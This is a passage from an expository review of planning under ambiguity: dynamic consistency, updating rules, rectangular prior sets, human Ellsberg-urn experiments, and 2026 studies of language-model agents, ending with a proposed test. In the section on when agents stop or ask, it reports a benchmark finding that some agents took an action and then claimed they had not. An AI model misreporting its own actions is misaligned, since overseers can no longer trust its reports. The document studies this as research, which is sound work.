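Spread-out priors therefore avoid the failure to learn that critics of full Bayesian updating point to, but they don't prevent reversals. With these priors, the matching bet is worth 0.67 at the start and 0.47 after either result, so the agent would plan to turn down a sure 0.55 but then take it after seeing the result. The conflict shrinks as the range narrows, which suggests that an agent is most prone to reversals during its first few calls to an unfamiliar tool.

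With a threshold, the result also depends on whether the agent can reconsider rates it has discarded. Suppose only 2 of the next 10 calls succeed, so the full record is 10 successes in 20. If the agent tests every original rate against the whole record, it keeps rates from 0.31 to 0.69. If it tests only the surviving rates against the new calls, it keeps rates from 0.53 to 0.63, which excludes the observed rate of 0.5. Kovach calls this a primacy effect, because early evidence has a lasting influence through the rates it removed.

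### Learning that leaves some ambiguity

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, avoid the primacy effect by repeating the test on the whole record after every observation. They also separate what an agent can learn from what it can't. Their main example is an urn of five balls. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white. The agent knows only that the other four include at least one of each colour. Each period, someone draws a ball, shows it to the agent and puts it back.

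In one version the urn never changes, so the agent can eventually learn its composition. In the second, a new administrator replaces the four balls every period, and only the coin-toss ball stays the same. The agent can still learn the colour of that ball but not what the next administrator will do. The second version seems closer to many software tools, where an agent can learn whether the installed release has a bug, but server load may vary for reasons the agent doesn't understand.

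For the changing urn, the agent considers many explanations of its record, each specifying what every past administrator might have done. It finds the explanation that gives the record the highest probability, and discards any that give it less than a fraction α of that probability. It bases its beliefs about the coin-toss ball on the explanations that remain. But it still assumes the next administrator could do anything the rules permit.

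More data can temporarily make the agent less certain. If three fifths of the draws are black and α is 0.001, the range of probabilities for the coin-toss ball widens between the 5th and the 20th draw before it narrows, because a longer record allows more combinations of unusual urns and a low α rules out few of them. If the agent never discarded an explanation, it could never determine the ball's colour, because the draws would fit both a black ball with about half of the other four black on average and a white ball with three of the other four black every time.

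Epstein and Schneider prove that, under some conditions, the agent's beliefs converge on the value of the fixed feature that best explains the record. The main conditions are that the observed frequencies stabilize and that a single value fits them best. The threshold affects only the speed of convergence. In the changing urn, the probability of drawing black is between 0.3 and 0.7 at the start. Once the agent knows that the coin-toss ball is black, the probability is between 0.4 and 0.8. The range is as wide as before, even though the agent has learned everything it can.

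The same paper applies the model to an investor who estimates the average return on shares. The range of estimates extends either side of the observed average by

λ + σ√(−2 log α) / √t

Here t is the number of months of data, σ is the volatility of returns, and λ measures the part that the investor can't learn. The second term halves when the amount of data quadruples, but λ doesn't change. As the range narrows, the investor holds more shares. In the corresponding Bayesian model, the investor's holding depends on the estimate but not on how much data supports it.

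This agent is also dynamically consistent. Epstein and Schneider use the range that passes the test after each history as the agent's set of next-step distributions, and these sets together determine a rectangular set. An agent that uses the hull of the fixed-rate set can't learn because its next-step range never narrows, but an agent can learn if it uses a rectangular set whose ranges narrow with the evidence.

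The agent still loses the hedge in the matching bet. With a threshold of one fifth, a single call can't rule out any rate between 0.2 and 0.8, so this agent values the bet at 0.2 from the start. Epstein and Schneider also acknowledge that they have no axioms for their learning rule, and that the modeller must decide in advance which features are learnable.

### How a limit on the average disappears

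A rectangular hull can become useless when the agent's knowledge limits an average over a long task. Suppose an agent will make 100 calls and trusts that at most 3 will fail on average. Its set contains every model in which the expected number of failures is at most 3, including these two:

- The first call surely fails and the rest succeed. The expected number of failures is 1.
- All 100 calls fail with probability 0.03, and otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is 3.

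Under the second model, if the first call fails, the other 99 are certain to fail too. The hull can combine the first model's prediction for the first call with the second model's predictions after a failure, which produces a model in which all 100 calls are certain to fail. Each part comes from a model the agent considered possible, but the combination has 100 expected failures instead of 3.

The problem grows with the length of the task. For a task of n calls with an average limit of 3 per cent, no original prior gives total failure a probability above 0.03. In the hull, this probability can be as high as 0.03n, capped at 1. The highest value is 0.06 for two calls, 0.3 for ten, and 1 for 34 or more.

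Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, find the same problem in sets that limit relative entropy, the measure of distance used in robust control. Relative entropy is also an average, since it weights the distance after each event by the event's probability. A model can therefore differ greatly from the reference model after an unlikely event and still meet the limit.

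In their two-period version, the hull places no limit at all on beliefs after an event whose reference probability is below

1 − exp(−ε)

where ε is the original limit on relative entropy. If ε is 0.05, this applies to any event with a probability below about 4.9 per cent. Suppose an agent makes calls that each return one of two outputs, which the reference model treats as equally likely. After five calls, every possible record has a probability of 1/32, or about 3.1 per cent. From the sixth call onwards, the hull therefore allows any predictions whatever.

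This weakens Epstein and Schneider's defence of building the hull from an entropy-based set. Hansen and Sargent reply that the hull would include statistically very implausible models and be too large for a useful maxmin decision. They prove that, in continuous time, the hull contains every model their framework allows. They prefer a dynamically consistent variational rule, which starts with a rectangular set of specific models and penalises other models by their distance from that set.

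### Limits that survive

An agent can keep a useful limit if the limit applies at every step. Suppose each call fails with probability at most 0.03, whatever happened earlier. Combining next-step distributions from different priors can't exceed this limit, so the set of priors that satisfy it is already rectangular.

A hard cap on failures also remains valid if the agent can count them. If at most 3 of 100 calls can fail, the agent can subtract the failures so far from 3 to find how many remain possible, so no combination of models that obey the cap can produce a fourth failure.

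The table compares the three limits for a task in which each successful call earns 1.

| What the agent trusts about 100 calls | Value with the original set | Value with the hull |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 failures on average | 97 | 0 |
| Each call fails with probability at most 0.03, whatever happened before | 97 | 97 |
| Never more than 3 failures | 97 | 97 |

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, show how to plan with a hard cap in a robust Markov decision process. Their agent has a normal model of its environment, and nature can depart from it only a limited number of times. The agent adds the number of remaining departures, d, to its description of the current state. For each action, it then takes the lower of two values:

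- The value if the normal model holds at this step and d stays the same.
- The worst value if nature departs from the model and d falls by 1.

The agent chooses the action for which this lower value is highest. Backward induction works because d contains everything the agent needs to know about earlier departures. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the cap.

This works only if the agent notices each departure. Mannor and colleagues give the example of a helicopter pilot, who can tell when there is a storm. They also consider a version in which nature chooses in advance which states depart from the normal model, and the agent never observes whether they do. That version is NP-hard in general but tractable if only the rewards are uncertain. A software agent can count timeouts and error codes but not calls that report success after silently losing data.

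They also show how to choose a cap from a failure rate. If each step departs from the normal model independently, and the expected number of departures is M, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total is at most

M + ⅓ log(1/δ) · [1 + √(1 + 18M / log(1/δ))]

For 100 calls with an independent failure probability of 0.03, this gives a cap of 10 failures at 99 per cent confidence. For 1,000 calls the cap is 48, or 4.8 per cent of the calls instead of 10 per cent. This kind of limit therefore becomes more useful as the task gets longer, while the hull of an average limit gets worse.

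The result depends heavily on calls failing independently, which software calls often don't, because one outage can break many of them. Under a hard cap on the number of failures, an agent that has seen the maximum treats every later call as certain to behave normally, even though a run of errors suggests that something is broken. A designer who uses a cap should probably let the agent abandon the model if failures cluster.

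### When the agent chooses what to look up

Rectangularity depends on the order in which information arrives. An agent with a search tool and a command line chooses that order itself, and it often picks the next file to read based on what it found in the last one.

Even with two unrelated tools, a set that is rectangular for one order of calls may not be rectangular for the other. Suppose each tool succeeds with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. If the agent expects to call tool 1 first, the rectangular set allows the success rate of tool 2 to depend on the result of tool 1. In one model in the set, tool 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and tool 2 succeeds with probability 0.8 if tool 1 succeeded and 0.2 if it failed. If the agent calls tool 2 first and it succeeds, this model gives tool 1 a success probability of about 0.94. That is outside the original range, so the set isn't rectangular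 for the new order.

One solution is to treat each lookup as an action and let the state record the whole history. The designer then specifies a set of next-step distributions for every combination of history and lookup, as in an (s,a)-rectangular decision process. The agent can plan by backward induction and stay consistent, but its beliefs about a fact may depend on which lookup it plans to use.

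The restore task gives an example. Suppose the agent in task 2 can run either the check on the live copy or a check of whether the backup is in format A, but not both. Under its original priors, its best plan after either check is worth 10/3. With a separate hull for each check, the format check is still worth 10/3, but the live-copy check is worth only 10/9, because its hull includes priors that put the probability of format A as low as 1/9. The agent would give up as much as 20/9 in payoff to run the format check instead.

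Enlarging the set until it is rectangular for every order doesn't help, because in the restore task it would then contain every distribution. A designer could instead fix the order of a small group of diagnostic commands and have a script run them together. The agent would receive all the results as one observation, so the order within the group would no longer matter. This works best for checks that take little time or compute and that the agent would nearly always want to run.

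### Outputs outside every foreseen case

An agent also has no plan to follow when a tool returns something it never considered, such as a legal notice in reply to a database query. Adding more priors over the outputs it foresaw doesn't help.

The simplest way to complete the plan is to add a branch for "anything else", with a fallback such as stopping to ask the operator. This branch treats all unexpected outputs alike, but when one arrives, the agent sees its contents. If the agent then finds a better action than the fallback, it is using information that the plan didn't take into account, so switching to that action isn't the kind of reversal that dynamic consistency rules out.

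The value of the fallback matters a great deal in a long task. Suppose the agent allows for a probability of up to 0.01 that any call returns something unforeseen, whatever happened before. Over 300 calls, the probability of at least one such output can reach about 95 per cent. If a plan earns 10 only if every output is foreseen, and nothing otherwise, its worst-case value is about 0.5, and the agent would rather take a sure payoff of 1 than begin. If the agent can ask the operator for help after an unforeseen output and still earn 6, the plan's worst-case value is about 6.2.

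## Do people's choices show these reversals?

In laboratory versions of Ellsberg's urn, many ambiguity-averse people reverse an earlier choice after learning something about the draw. They violate dynamic consistency more often than consequentialism. The evidence comes from a few experiments with one message per problem and small or hypothetical prizes, and their results conflict on whether people anticipate the reversal.

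### Which updating rule fits better

Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues (2000), in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs*, told economics students about an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. An imaginary prize of 1,000 French francs depended on the colour of one ball. The experimenters interviewed 44 students individually, and another 62 answered in writing.

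The students first chose between red and blue, then between "red or yellow" and "blue or yellow". Of the 106 students, 70 preferred red and then "blue or yellow", and the experimenters classed them as ambiguity-averse. The students then heard that the ball had been drawn and wasn't yellow, and chose between red and blue again.

The two updating rules predict different answers, as they do in the restore task. Red corresponds to format A and blue to format B, so an ambiguity-averse student should pick red under full Bayesian updating and blue under maximum-likelihood updating.

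Of the 70 ambiguity-averse students, 42 picked red and 17 picked blue. The other 11 were indifferent or couldn't decide. Full Bayesian updating therefore fits the choices of more than twice as many students as maximum-likelihood updating does.

However, a student who preferred red before the message and kept to that plan would also pick red afterwards. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) point out in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment* that because Cohen and colleagues asked only one question after the message, they had to assume that the students satisfied consequentialism.

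The result may also depend on the kind of information people receive. The students learned something about one draw but nothing about the contents of the urn. Cohen and colleagues cite a proposal by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade that full Bayesian updating suits information about a single draw and maximum-likelihood updating suits information about the urn's contents. People who saw a long series of draws might therefore update differently.

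### Both tasks in one experiment

Dominiak and colleagues tested both of Ellsberg's pairs using a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, of which 10 were yellow and 20 were blue or green in unknown proportion. Subjects chose between betting on yellow and betting on blue, and between betting on "yellow or green" and betting on "blue or green". They then chose again in each pair, supposing they had learned that the ball drawn wasn't green. The restore task has the same structure, with format A in place of yellow, format B in place of blue and an intact copy in place of green.

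The experiment took place in Mannheim in 2008 with 90 subjects, who received 4 euros for each winning bet. They rated the strength of each preference from 0 to 5. Dominiak and colleagues excluded the six who gave a zero, treating them as indifferent. The table shows which properties the other 84 satisfied.

| Properties satisfied | Ambiguity-averse | Ambiguity-neutral | Ambiguity-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
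| Both | not possible | 21 | not possible |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | not possible | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 32 | 6 |

Of the 35 ambiguity-averse subjects who satisfied only consequentialism, 29 bet on yellow in both pairs after the message, as full Bayesian updating predicts. In the restore task, they would have abandoned tool B in task 1. The other six bet on blue in both pairs, as maximum-likelihood updating predicts.

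Someone who answered all four questions at random would satisfy consequentialism half the time but would be dynamically consistent only a quarter of the time. Among the 52 subjects who weren't ambiguity-neutral, 79 per cent satisfied consequentialism, well above chance, and 12 per cent were dynamically consistent, below chance. The difference in chance rates therefore doesn't fully explain the gap.

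The experiment has some weaknesses. Subjects only imagined receiving the message and never stated a plan. Their earlier choices were simple bets, which are equivalent to plans only if people don't care when they learn things.

Subjects could also hedge across questions, because every bet paid out and all the draws came from the same bucket. Someone who bet on blue and on "yellow or green" could expect one win in total, whatever the bucket contained. The ambiguity-averse choices, yellow and "blue or green", have the same expected total. A subject who considered all the questions together might therefore not have shown their ambiguity aversion.

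### A real message and a small price

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues asked 157 subjects in Rotterdam to choose a bet for each message they might receive, then gave them one of those messages. At the start, each subject drew a sealed envelope containing the one decision that would count for payment, so they had no reason to hedge between questions. A winning bet paid 10 euros.

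Bleichrodt and colleagues first measured attitudes to ambiguity with a bag of 100 cards. Thirty-three were red, and a participant with no stake in the bets secretly decided how many of the other 67 were blue and how many yellow. Bets on blue and on yellow had an average chance of winning of 33.5 per cent, against 33 per cent for red, so choosing red lowered expected winnings by about 5 cents. The experimenters classed subjects as ambiguity-averse if they chose red anyway and then preferred a bet on "blue or yellow" to a two-colour bet that included red. Fifty-one subjects were ambiguity-averse, 66 were ambiguity-neutral, 12 were ambiguity-seeking and 28 showed a mixed pattern.

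A second bag held 200 numbered cards, with the same mix of colours among the odd and even numbers. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins with 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the split between blue and yellow, while betting on red for both wins with 66. The experimenters then announced whether the card was odd or even, and subjects chose a colour again.

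As in task 1 of the restore task, the plan has known odds only because its two branches offset each other, and the message removes one branch. After "odd", blue has an unknown chance of winning, while red wins with 33 cards out of 100.

A subject was dynamically consistent if they stayed with the colour they had named. To test consequentialism, Bleichrodt and colleagues compared the final choice with the subject's bet on the first bag, which offered the same known chance for red. The comparison assumes that subjects saw the two bags as equivalent, although different people had filled them.

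The reported figures imply the following numbers for the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects:

- 19 satisfied only consequentialism.
- 8 satisfied only dynamic consistency.
- 5 satisfied neither.
- 19 satisfied both.

Ambiguity aversion should make it impossible to satisfy both, yet the last group did. Of its 19 members, 18 had named red for both odd and even cards, even though the hedge offered slightly better odds. Red was still unambiguous after the announcement, so they had no reason to change.

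A maxmin agent with a rectangular hull would also choose red for both, because the hull allows the colours to divide differently among odd and even cards. But the subjects didn't know that they would hear a message and choose again, so they had no later choice to prepare for. Bleichrodt and colleagues think the subjects took a mental shortcut, since red is obviously unambiguous and working out the hedge gains only 5 cents.

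The most direct evidence of reversal comes from the 22 ambiguity-averse subjects who chose a hedge. After the announcement, 17 of them switched to red and 4 kept their colour. Among ambiguity-neutral subjects who had chosen the same hedges, only 10 per cent switched to red.

### Changed preferences or noise

A different answer to a repeated question may only mean that the subject was careless or had no firm preference. The ambiguity-neutral subjects give a rough measure of this noise, because a Bayesian has no reason to change their answer. In Mannheim, 11 of the 32 ambiguity-neutral subjects were dynamically inconsistent, compared with 40 of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects. In Rotterdam the rates were 21 and 47 per cent. Noise could therefore explain some of the reversals, but probably not the whole difference between the groups.

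The Mannheim comparison may exaggerate the effect of ambiguity aversion, because someone who answered at random and happened to match the ambiguity-averse pattern would appear dynamically inconsistent three times out of four. But random answering doesn't explain the later choices well. Of the 46 ambiguity-averse subjects, 35 bet on the same colour in both pairs after the message; if they had chosen at random, about half would have done so.

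Each study's method of identifying indifferent subjects also has a drawback. The ratings in Mannheim had no effect on payment, so subjects had little reason to think about them carefully. The 5-cent price in Rotterdam could make a weakly ambiguity-averse person look neutral. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest trying larger penalties, but note that these would hide more ambiguity aversion.

The Mannheim ratings suggest that people who reversed their choices found the later questions harder. Subjects who satisfied both properties lost less confidence after the message than those who violated at least one.

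### Whether people foresee their reversals

To find out whether people anticipate their later choices, an experimenter must tell them that they will choose again. *Dynamic Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Georgalos, 2020) reports an experiment that did this with 58 subjects and 60 two-stage problems. A transparent machine held 20 balls in three colours, moving too fast to count. Subjects divided a budget between the colours, knowing that they would be paid according to the amount on the colour drawn. They then learned one colour that hadn't been drawn, lost what they had placed on it, and could redistribute the rest.

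In Georgalos's worked example, an ambiguity-averse subject thinks yellow is the most likely colour and blue the least likely, and then hears "not red". The three types of agent respond differently:

- A plan-keeping subject leaves the remaining money where it is.
- A naive subject moves some of it from yellow to blue.
- A foresighted subject has placed more on blue from the start than the naive one, and now moves some of it to yellow.

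Georgalos fitted a model of each type to each subject's choices. About half the subjects behaved like ordinary Bayesians. Of the others, most were foresighted, a few were naive and very few were plan-keeping. If this is right, most people who are prone to reversals take them into account when they make their first choice.

This conclusion depends on the models' assumptions that subjects weigh the worst and best expected utility over a set of priors, and that a particular function describes their attitude to risk. The experiment also can't show which updating rule people use, because full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating make the same predictions in this setting.

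Caferra, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, found a very different result with students in Bari. In each of 35 problems, subjects divided 40 units of money between left and right. After a random move to one side, they divided the money they had placed there between left and right again. A second random move then determined the payoff. Flickering coloured squares gave an impression of the probabilities without stating them. One group of 58 played for money, and another 58 made hypothetical choices.

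| Best-fitting type | Paid subjects | Unpaid subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 57% | 67% |
| Plan-keeping | 36% | 24% |
| Foresighted | 2% | 0% |
| Myopic | 5% | 9% |

Caferra and colleagues conclude that many people are not dynamically inconsistent. But none of their four types is a naive agent that makes a complete plan and later abandons it. Their myopic type treats each stage as the last, so it makes no plan for the second stage. The low share of myopic people therefore doesn't show that such reversals are rare.

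The method Caferra and colleagues used also has trouble telling the types apart. When they tested it on simulated expected-utility maximisers, it classified only 50 per cent correctly and labelled another 38 per cent as plan-keeping and 12 per cent as foresighted. The results for the paid group could therefore look much the same if nearly everyone in it had maximised expected utility. This comparison is rough, because the method penalised models with more parameters for real subjects but not for simulated ones.

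Georgalos's experiment gives better evidence about foresight because it includes a naive type that makes a full plan. But neither experiment let subjects pay to avoid the message, though that would have tested foresight more directly.

### Which property people give up

Among all subjects, whatever their attitude to ambiguity, 77 per cent in Mannheim and 73 per cent in Rotterdam satisfied consequentialism. Fewer satisfied dynamic consistency: 32 per cent in Mannheim and 66 per cent in Rotterdam. The Rotterdam figure falls to 39 per cent if subjects who chose red for both odd and even cards don't count as dynamically consistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that a theory meant to describe ambiguity-averse people should not assume dynamic consistency.

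Few ambiguity-averse subjects satisfied only dynamic consistency, which counts against plan-keeping rules such as Hanany and Klibanoff's as descriptions of typical behaviour. This result is easier to reconcile with Siniscalchi's approach, especially if Georgalos is right that most ambiguity-averse people foresee their later choices.

The results don't show that giving up dynamic consistency is reasonable. In Rotterdam, going back on a hedge cost subjects about 5 cents in expected winnings, so they had little reason to reconsider. Each problem had only one message, so the experiments also can't show whether people would learn to keep their plans in a longer task, where the losses from repeated reversals could add up.

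## Do language-model agents show them, and how could one find out?

A limited search found no experiment that directly tests language-model agents for plan reversals under ambiguity. Such an experiment would ask an agent for a plan, give it an observation that the plan allowed for, and record whether it still follows the plan. Researchers have studied parts of the question, mostly in 2026, by measuring whether models avoid unknown odds in a single choice, how much agents vary between identical runs, and how often agents carry out the plans they write.

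### Ambiguity aversion in a single choice

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked open-weight language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families to choose between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. A red ball won a prize, such as 30 dollars, and a black ball won nothing. They varied the size of the prize, the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose the urn with known odds.

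Most of these models chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. (The paper plots the rates without listing them.) One version of Olmo 3 seemed neutral, but its answers mostly depended on the order of the options.

A general dislike of risk probably doesn't explain the result. When the odds were known, the smallest Qwen3 model switched between a gamble and a sure amount almost exactly where their expected values were equal.

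However, the models may not be ambiguity-averse in Ellsberg's sense. Only red wins, so a model with a single prior would also choose the known urn if it assumed that fewer than half of the unknown balls were red. Testing for Ellsberg's pattern requires bets on both colours. A model that assumed an even split would be indifferent between the urns, and a slight tendency to pick the option with stated odds could then lead it to choose the known urn nearly 100 per cent of the time. The Rotterdam experiment with people avoided such ties by making the known option slightly worse.

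Tak and colleagues also tested the independence axiom, which matters for consistency when the odds are known. They asked each model to choose between two gambles, then mixed both with the same third outcome and asked again. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied this and three other axioms more often than models that didn't. But the researchers told the models in this test to maximise their monetary gain, which may have produced some of the consistency.

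Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, also used Ellsberg-style urns, along with a task about insurance claims, but measured something else. In Helzner's model, the probability that an agent chooses an option is proportional to

exp(α × the option's expected utility)

An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always chooses the best option. Helzner tested whether α changed with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He found a clear effect in two of the four combinations of task and model. The formula assumes a single prior, so it could treat an ambiguity-averse choice as a random error. Helzner says the method can't test for ambiguity aversion.

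### Variation between runs

Language models often behave differently when they repeat the same task, so an agent that plans to use tool B in one run and uses tool A in another hasn't necessarily reversed a plan. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several articles for facts. The average number of different action sequences per question ranged from 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on half of the questions.

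Attitudes to risk seem more stable. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Each participant first rated how risky the situation was and then chose a more or less cautious action. Across trials it rated as similarly risky, each model made its most common decision 80 to nearly 100 per cent of the time. Five of the six models also ranked in almost the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

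Neither experiment tests whether an agent that has made a plan still prefers it after an observation. Mehta compared separate runs, and Sun and colleagues reset each model's memory between trials. Their results do show how much noise an experimenter should expect.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares agents' actions with beliefs decoded from the models' internal activity. Over 3,194 decisions, the actions fitted the beliefs better after the model had reasoned, although the beliefs became less certain. The paper compares beliefs and actions at the same moment, so an agent could do well and yet abandon its plans. The result still suggests testing models both with and without written reasoning.

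### How often agents follow written plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task step by step, with the plan in their context (the text a model can read as it works). A program checked whether the agent had carried out all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

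| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Agents departed from longer plans more often. On ALFWorld, 37 to 50 per cent of runs with four or five planned steps passed the check for following the plan, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven did. Some decline is inevitable, since a longer plan has more steps to miss. The check is also rough. Its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35.

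These departures aren't evidence of dynamic inconsistency, because the plans are mostly lists or trees of steps, not instructions for each possible output. An agent that gets an unexpected result may have good reason to leave its plan. Oota and colleagues also ran the models in programs that enforced a way of working, including one that followed a fixed plan to the end and another that revised the remaining steps as results came in. Revising had the higher success rate in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and the fixed plan did better in the other five. On software repairs, for example, Gemma solved 25 per cent of the tasks with a fixed plan and 17 per cent with revisions.

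Developers often write the agent's plan themselves. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software. The standard plan in the agent's instructions was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and test the result, in that order. The experimenters also removed the plan, changed it, or repeated it every five steps.

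Agents often followed habits from training instead of the instructions. Two of the models followed much of the standard plan even when they were given no plan. When the plan told agents to edit the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first. GPT-5 mini skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems but followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like sensible adaptation than inconsistency.

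The paper suggests that error messages and file contents may also crowd out the plan as the record grows. The reminders offer some support for this, since they made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely, and success rates rose across the models. Technical failures can also look like abandoned plans. When the experimenters removed the step of reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-R1 produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases, which led to repeated errors and ended the runs.

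*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a search agent that submitted a final answer without completing the investigation steps in its latest plan. The paper's grading instructions assess explicit replanning separately. This is useful because an agent that announces a new plan leaves a record of the change. But that record doesn't show whether the agent, before seeing the observation that preceded the change, would have chosen to respond to it in the same way.

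### When agents stop or ask

A cautious agent may also decide not to act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask for clarification in the other. For instance, a document's properties might list it as the 2024 version while the official registry lists 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

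Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, the models completed 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done and held back correctly on 59.1 per cent of the others. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but didn't say why it had stopped. In another 2.6 per cent, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't.

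In some tasks, the problem became visible only after a tool call. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the problem had already appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on. The agent may have been too committed to its plan, missed the warning, or judged it unimportant. Agents weren't asked beforehand what they would do if such a warning appeared. Each task was also run only once per model, so a single failure could be noise.

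The models did worst when they found conflicting evidence, passing 28 per cent of those pairs on average. This seems to conflict with the urn results, since an ambiguity-averse agent should be more willing to ask for help when it can't tell which source is right. The two experiments used different models, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a preference for known odds in a written question may not carry over to work with tools.

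All of these results come from benchmarks, so they can't establish how often agents in everyday use abandon plans or stop to ask.

### Which theoretical agent a design resembles

Comparing language-model agents to the agents in the theory requires interpretation, because a language model has no explicit set of priors and the caution it learned in training need not follow the maxmin rule. The comparison is easiest when the program around the model imposes a specific decision rule.

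Developers can train an agent on the outcomes of whole tasks and then let it carry out a starting plan without recalculating. Suppose training rewarded the worst average result over many simulated restore tasks, each with a different probability of format B. The best policy for task 1 would use tool B after "not intact", and the trained agent would follow it. If training instead rewarded the average result over all the simulations, their mix would act as a single prior. The agent would then learn to use the same tool in both tasks, the one for whichever format was more common among damaged copies.

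A program could also prompt the model, after every output, to imagine the worst plausible situation and choose the best action for it. The resulting agent is naive if it plans without foreseeing that its worst case will change.

A foresighted agent has to simulate its own later choices. If it assumes in the simulation that it will follow the plan that looks best now, it is still naive. One of the programs that Oota and colleagues tested carries out several candidate plans independently and then selects the most promising run. It compares plans after running them instead of predicting its later choices, so it works only where the agent can make several attempts.

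An agent that keeps a written plan may be plan-keeping if it also records its reasons for the plan, including what an intact copy would have earned. A reminder that repeats only the steps leaves out the reasons, which a plan-keeping agent needs.

A model can make the same choices as these agents by following a simple habit. Suppose it always favours the option with the best stated odds. In task 1 it plans to use tool B, because that plan has a stated 2/3 chance. After "not intact", the only stated number that applies to either tool is the original 1/3 for format A, so the model switches to tool A. In task 2 it uses tool A throughout. A full Bayesian agent makes the same choices, but this model has no set of priors and is relying on an outdated probability.

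### A test based on the restore task

The restore task needs a lower probability for format A, 0.32 instead of 1/3, before it can serve as a test. At 1/3, an agent that assumes an even split between format B and an intact copy gives all three states the same probability, so it is indifferent between the tools and could produce any pattern of choices. With the change, this agent prefers tool B in both tasks, while a maxmin agent still plans on tool B in task 1 and tool A in task 2.

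The experiment would have four steps:

1. Give the agent task 1 or task 2, with neutral names for the tools and formats. State the payoffs, but don't tell the agent to maximise its average payoff, which could hide ambiguity aversion.
2. Ask which tool it wants to use if the check reports "not intact". Tell it that a script will carry out this instruction in half of the sessions, so that its answer matters.
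3. In the other sessions, run the check on a damaged copy and return the message.
4. Let the agent choose a tool, either with its plan still in the context or after deleting the plan and the question that prompted it.

Deleting the plan matters because a model may repeat its earlier answer just to be consistent with its context. Human subjects can't forget a plan on request, but a language model with no other stored memory can't access text that an experimenter removes from its context. Both versions should keep the task description, including what an intact copy would have earned.

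The control would use the same tasks with known probabilities. If format B has probability 0.16, tool A is better in both tasks, before and after the check. If it has probability 0.52, tool B is better throughout. If a model changes its choice in these versions, the cause is noise or misunderstanding, not ambiguity. The control should also include probabilities close to 0.32, where the tools are almost equally good and accidental reversals are more likely.

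With 100 independent runs of each version, the margin of error for a single rate is at most about 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. Experimenters should also vary the wording, swap the tools' names and change the order of the options. Otherwise, a model that always picks the first option could appear to have a consistent preference.

### What each agent would do

The table gives the tool that each type of agent plans to use after "not intact", followed by the tool it actually uses, assuming the agent can recall or recalculate what it needs to keep its plan.

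| Agent | Task 1: plan, then choice | Task 2: plan, then choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin with full Bayesian updating | B, then A | A, then A |
| Maxmin with maximum-likelihood updating | B, then B | A, then B |
| Maxmin with the rectangular hull | A, then A | A, then A |
| Plan-keeping | B, then B | A, then A |
| Single prior, format B less likely than A | A, then A | A, then A |
| Single prior, format B more likely than A | B, then B | B, then B |

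A model would show the reversal if it planned to use tool B in most runs of task 1 and then mostly used tool A, with far fewer changes in the control. Both tasks are necessary because an experimenter couldn't use task 1 alone to tell a plan-keeping agent from one that uses maximum-likelihood updating, or from a Bayesian agent that assigns format B a higher probability.

The test can't distinguish an agent with the rectangular hull from a single-prior agent that thinks format A is more likely. A choice between task 2 with only tool A installed and task 1 with only tool B installed would separate them, because the hull reverses this preference. Any single-prior agent chooses task 1, but the agent with the hull chooses task 2.

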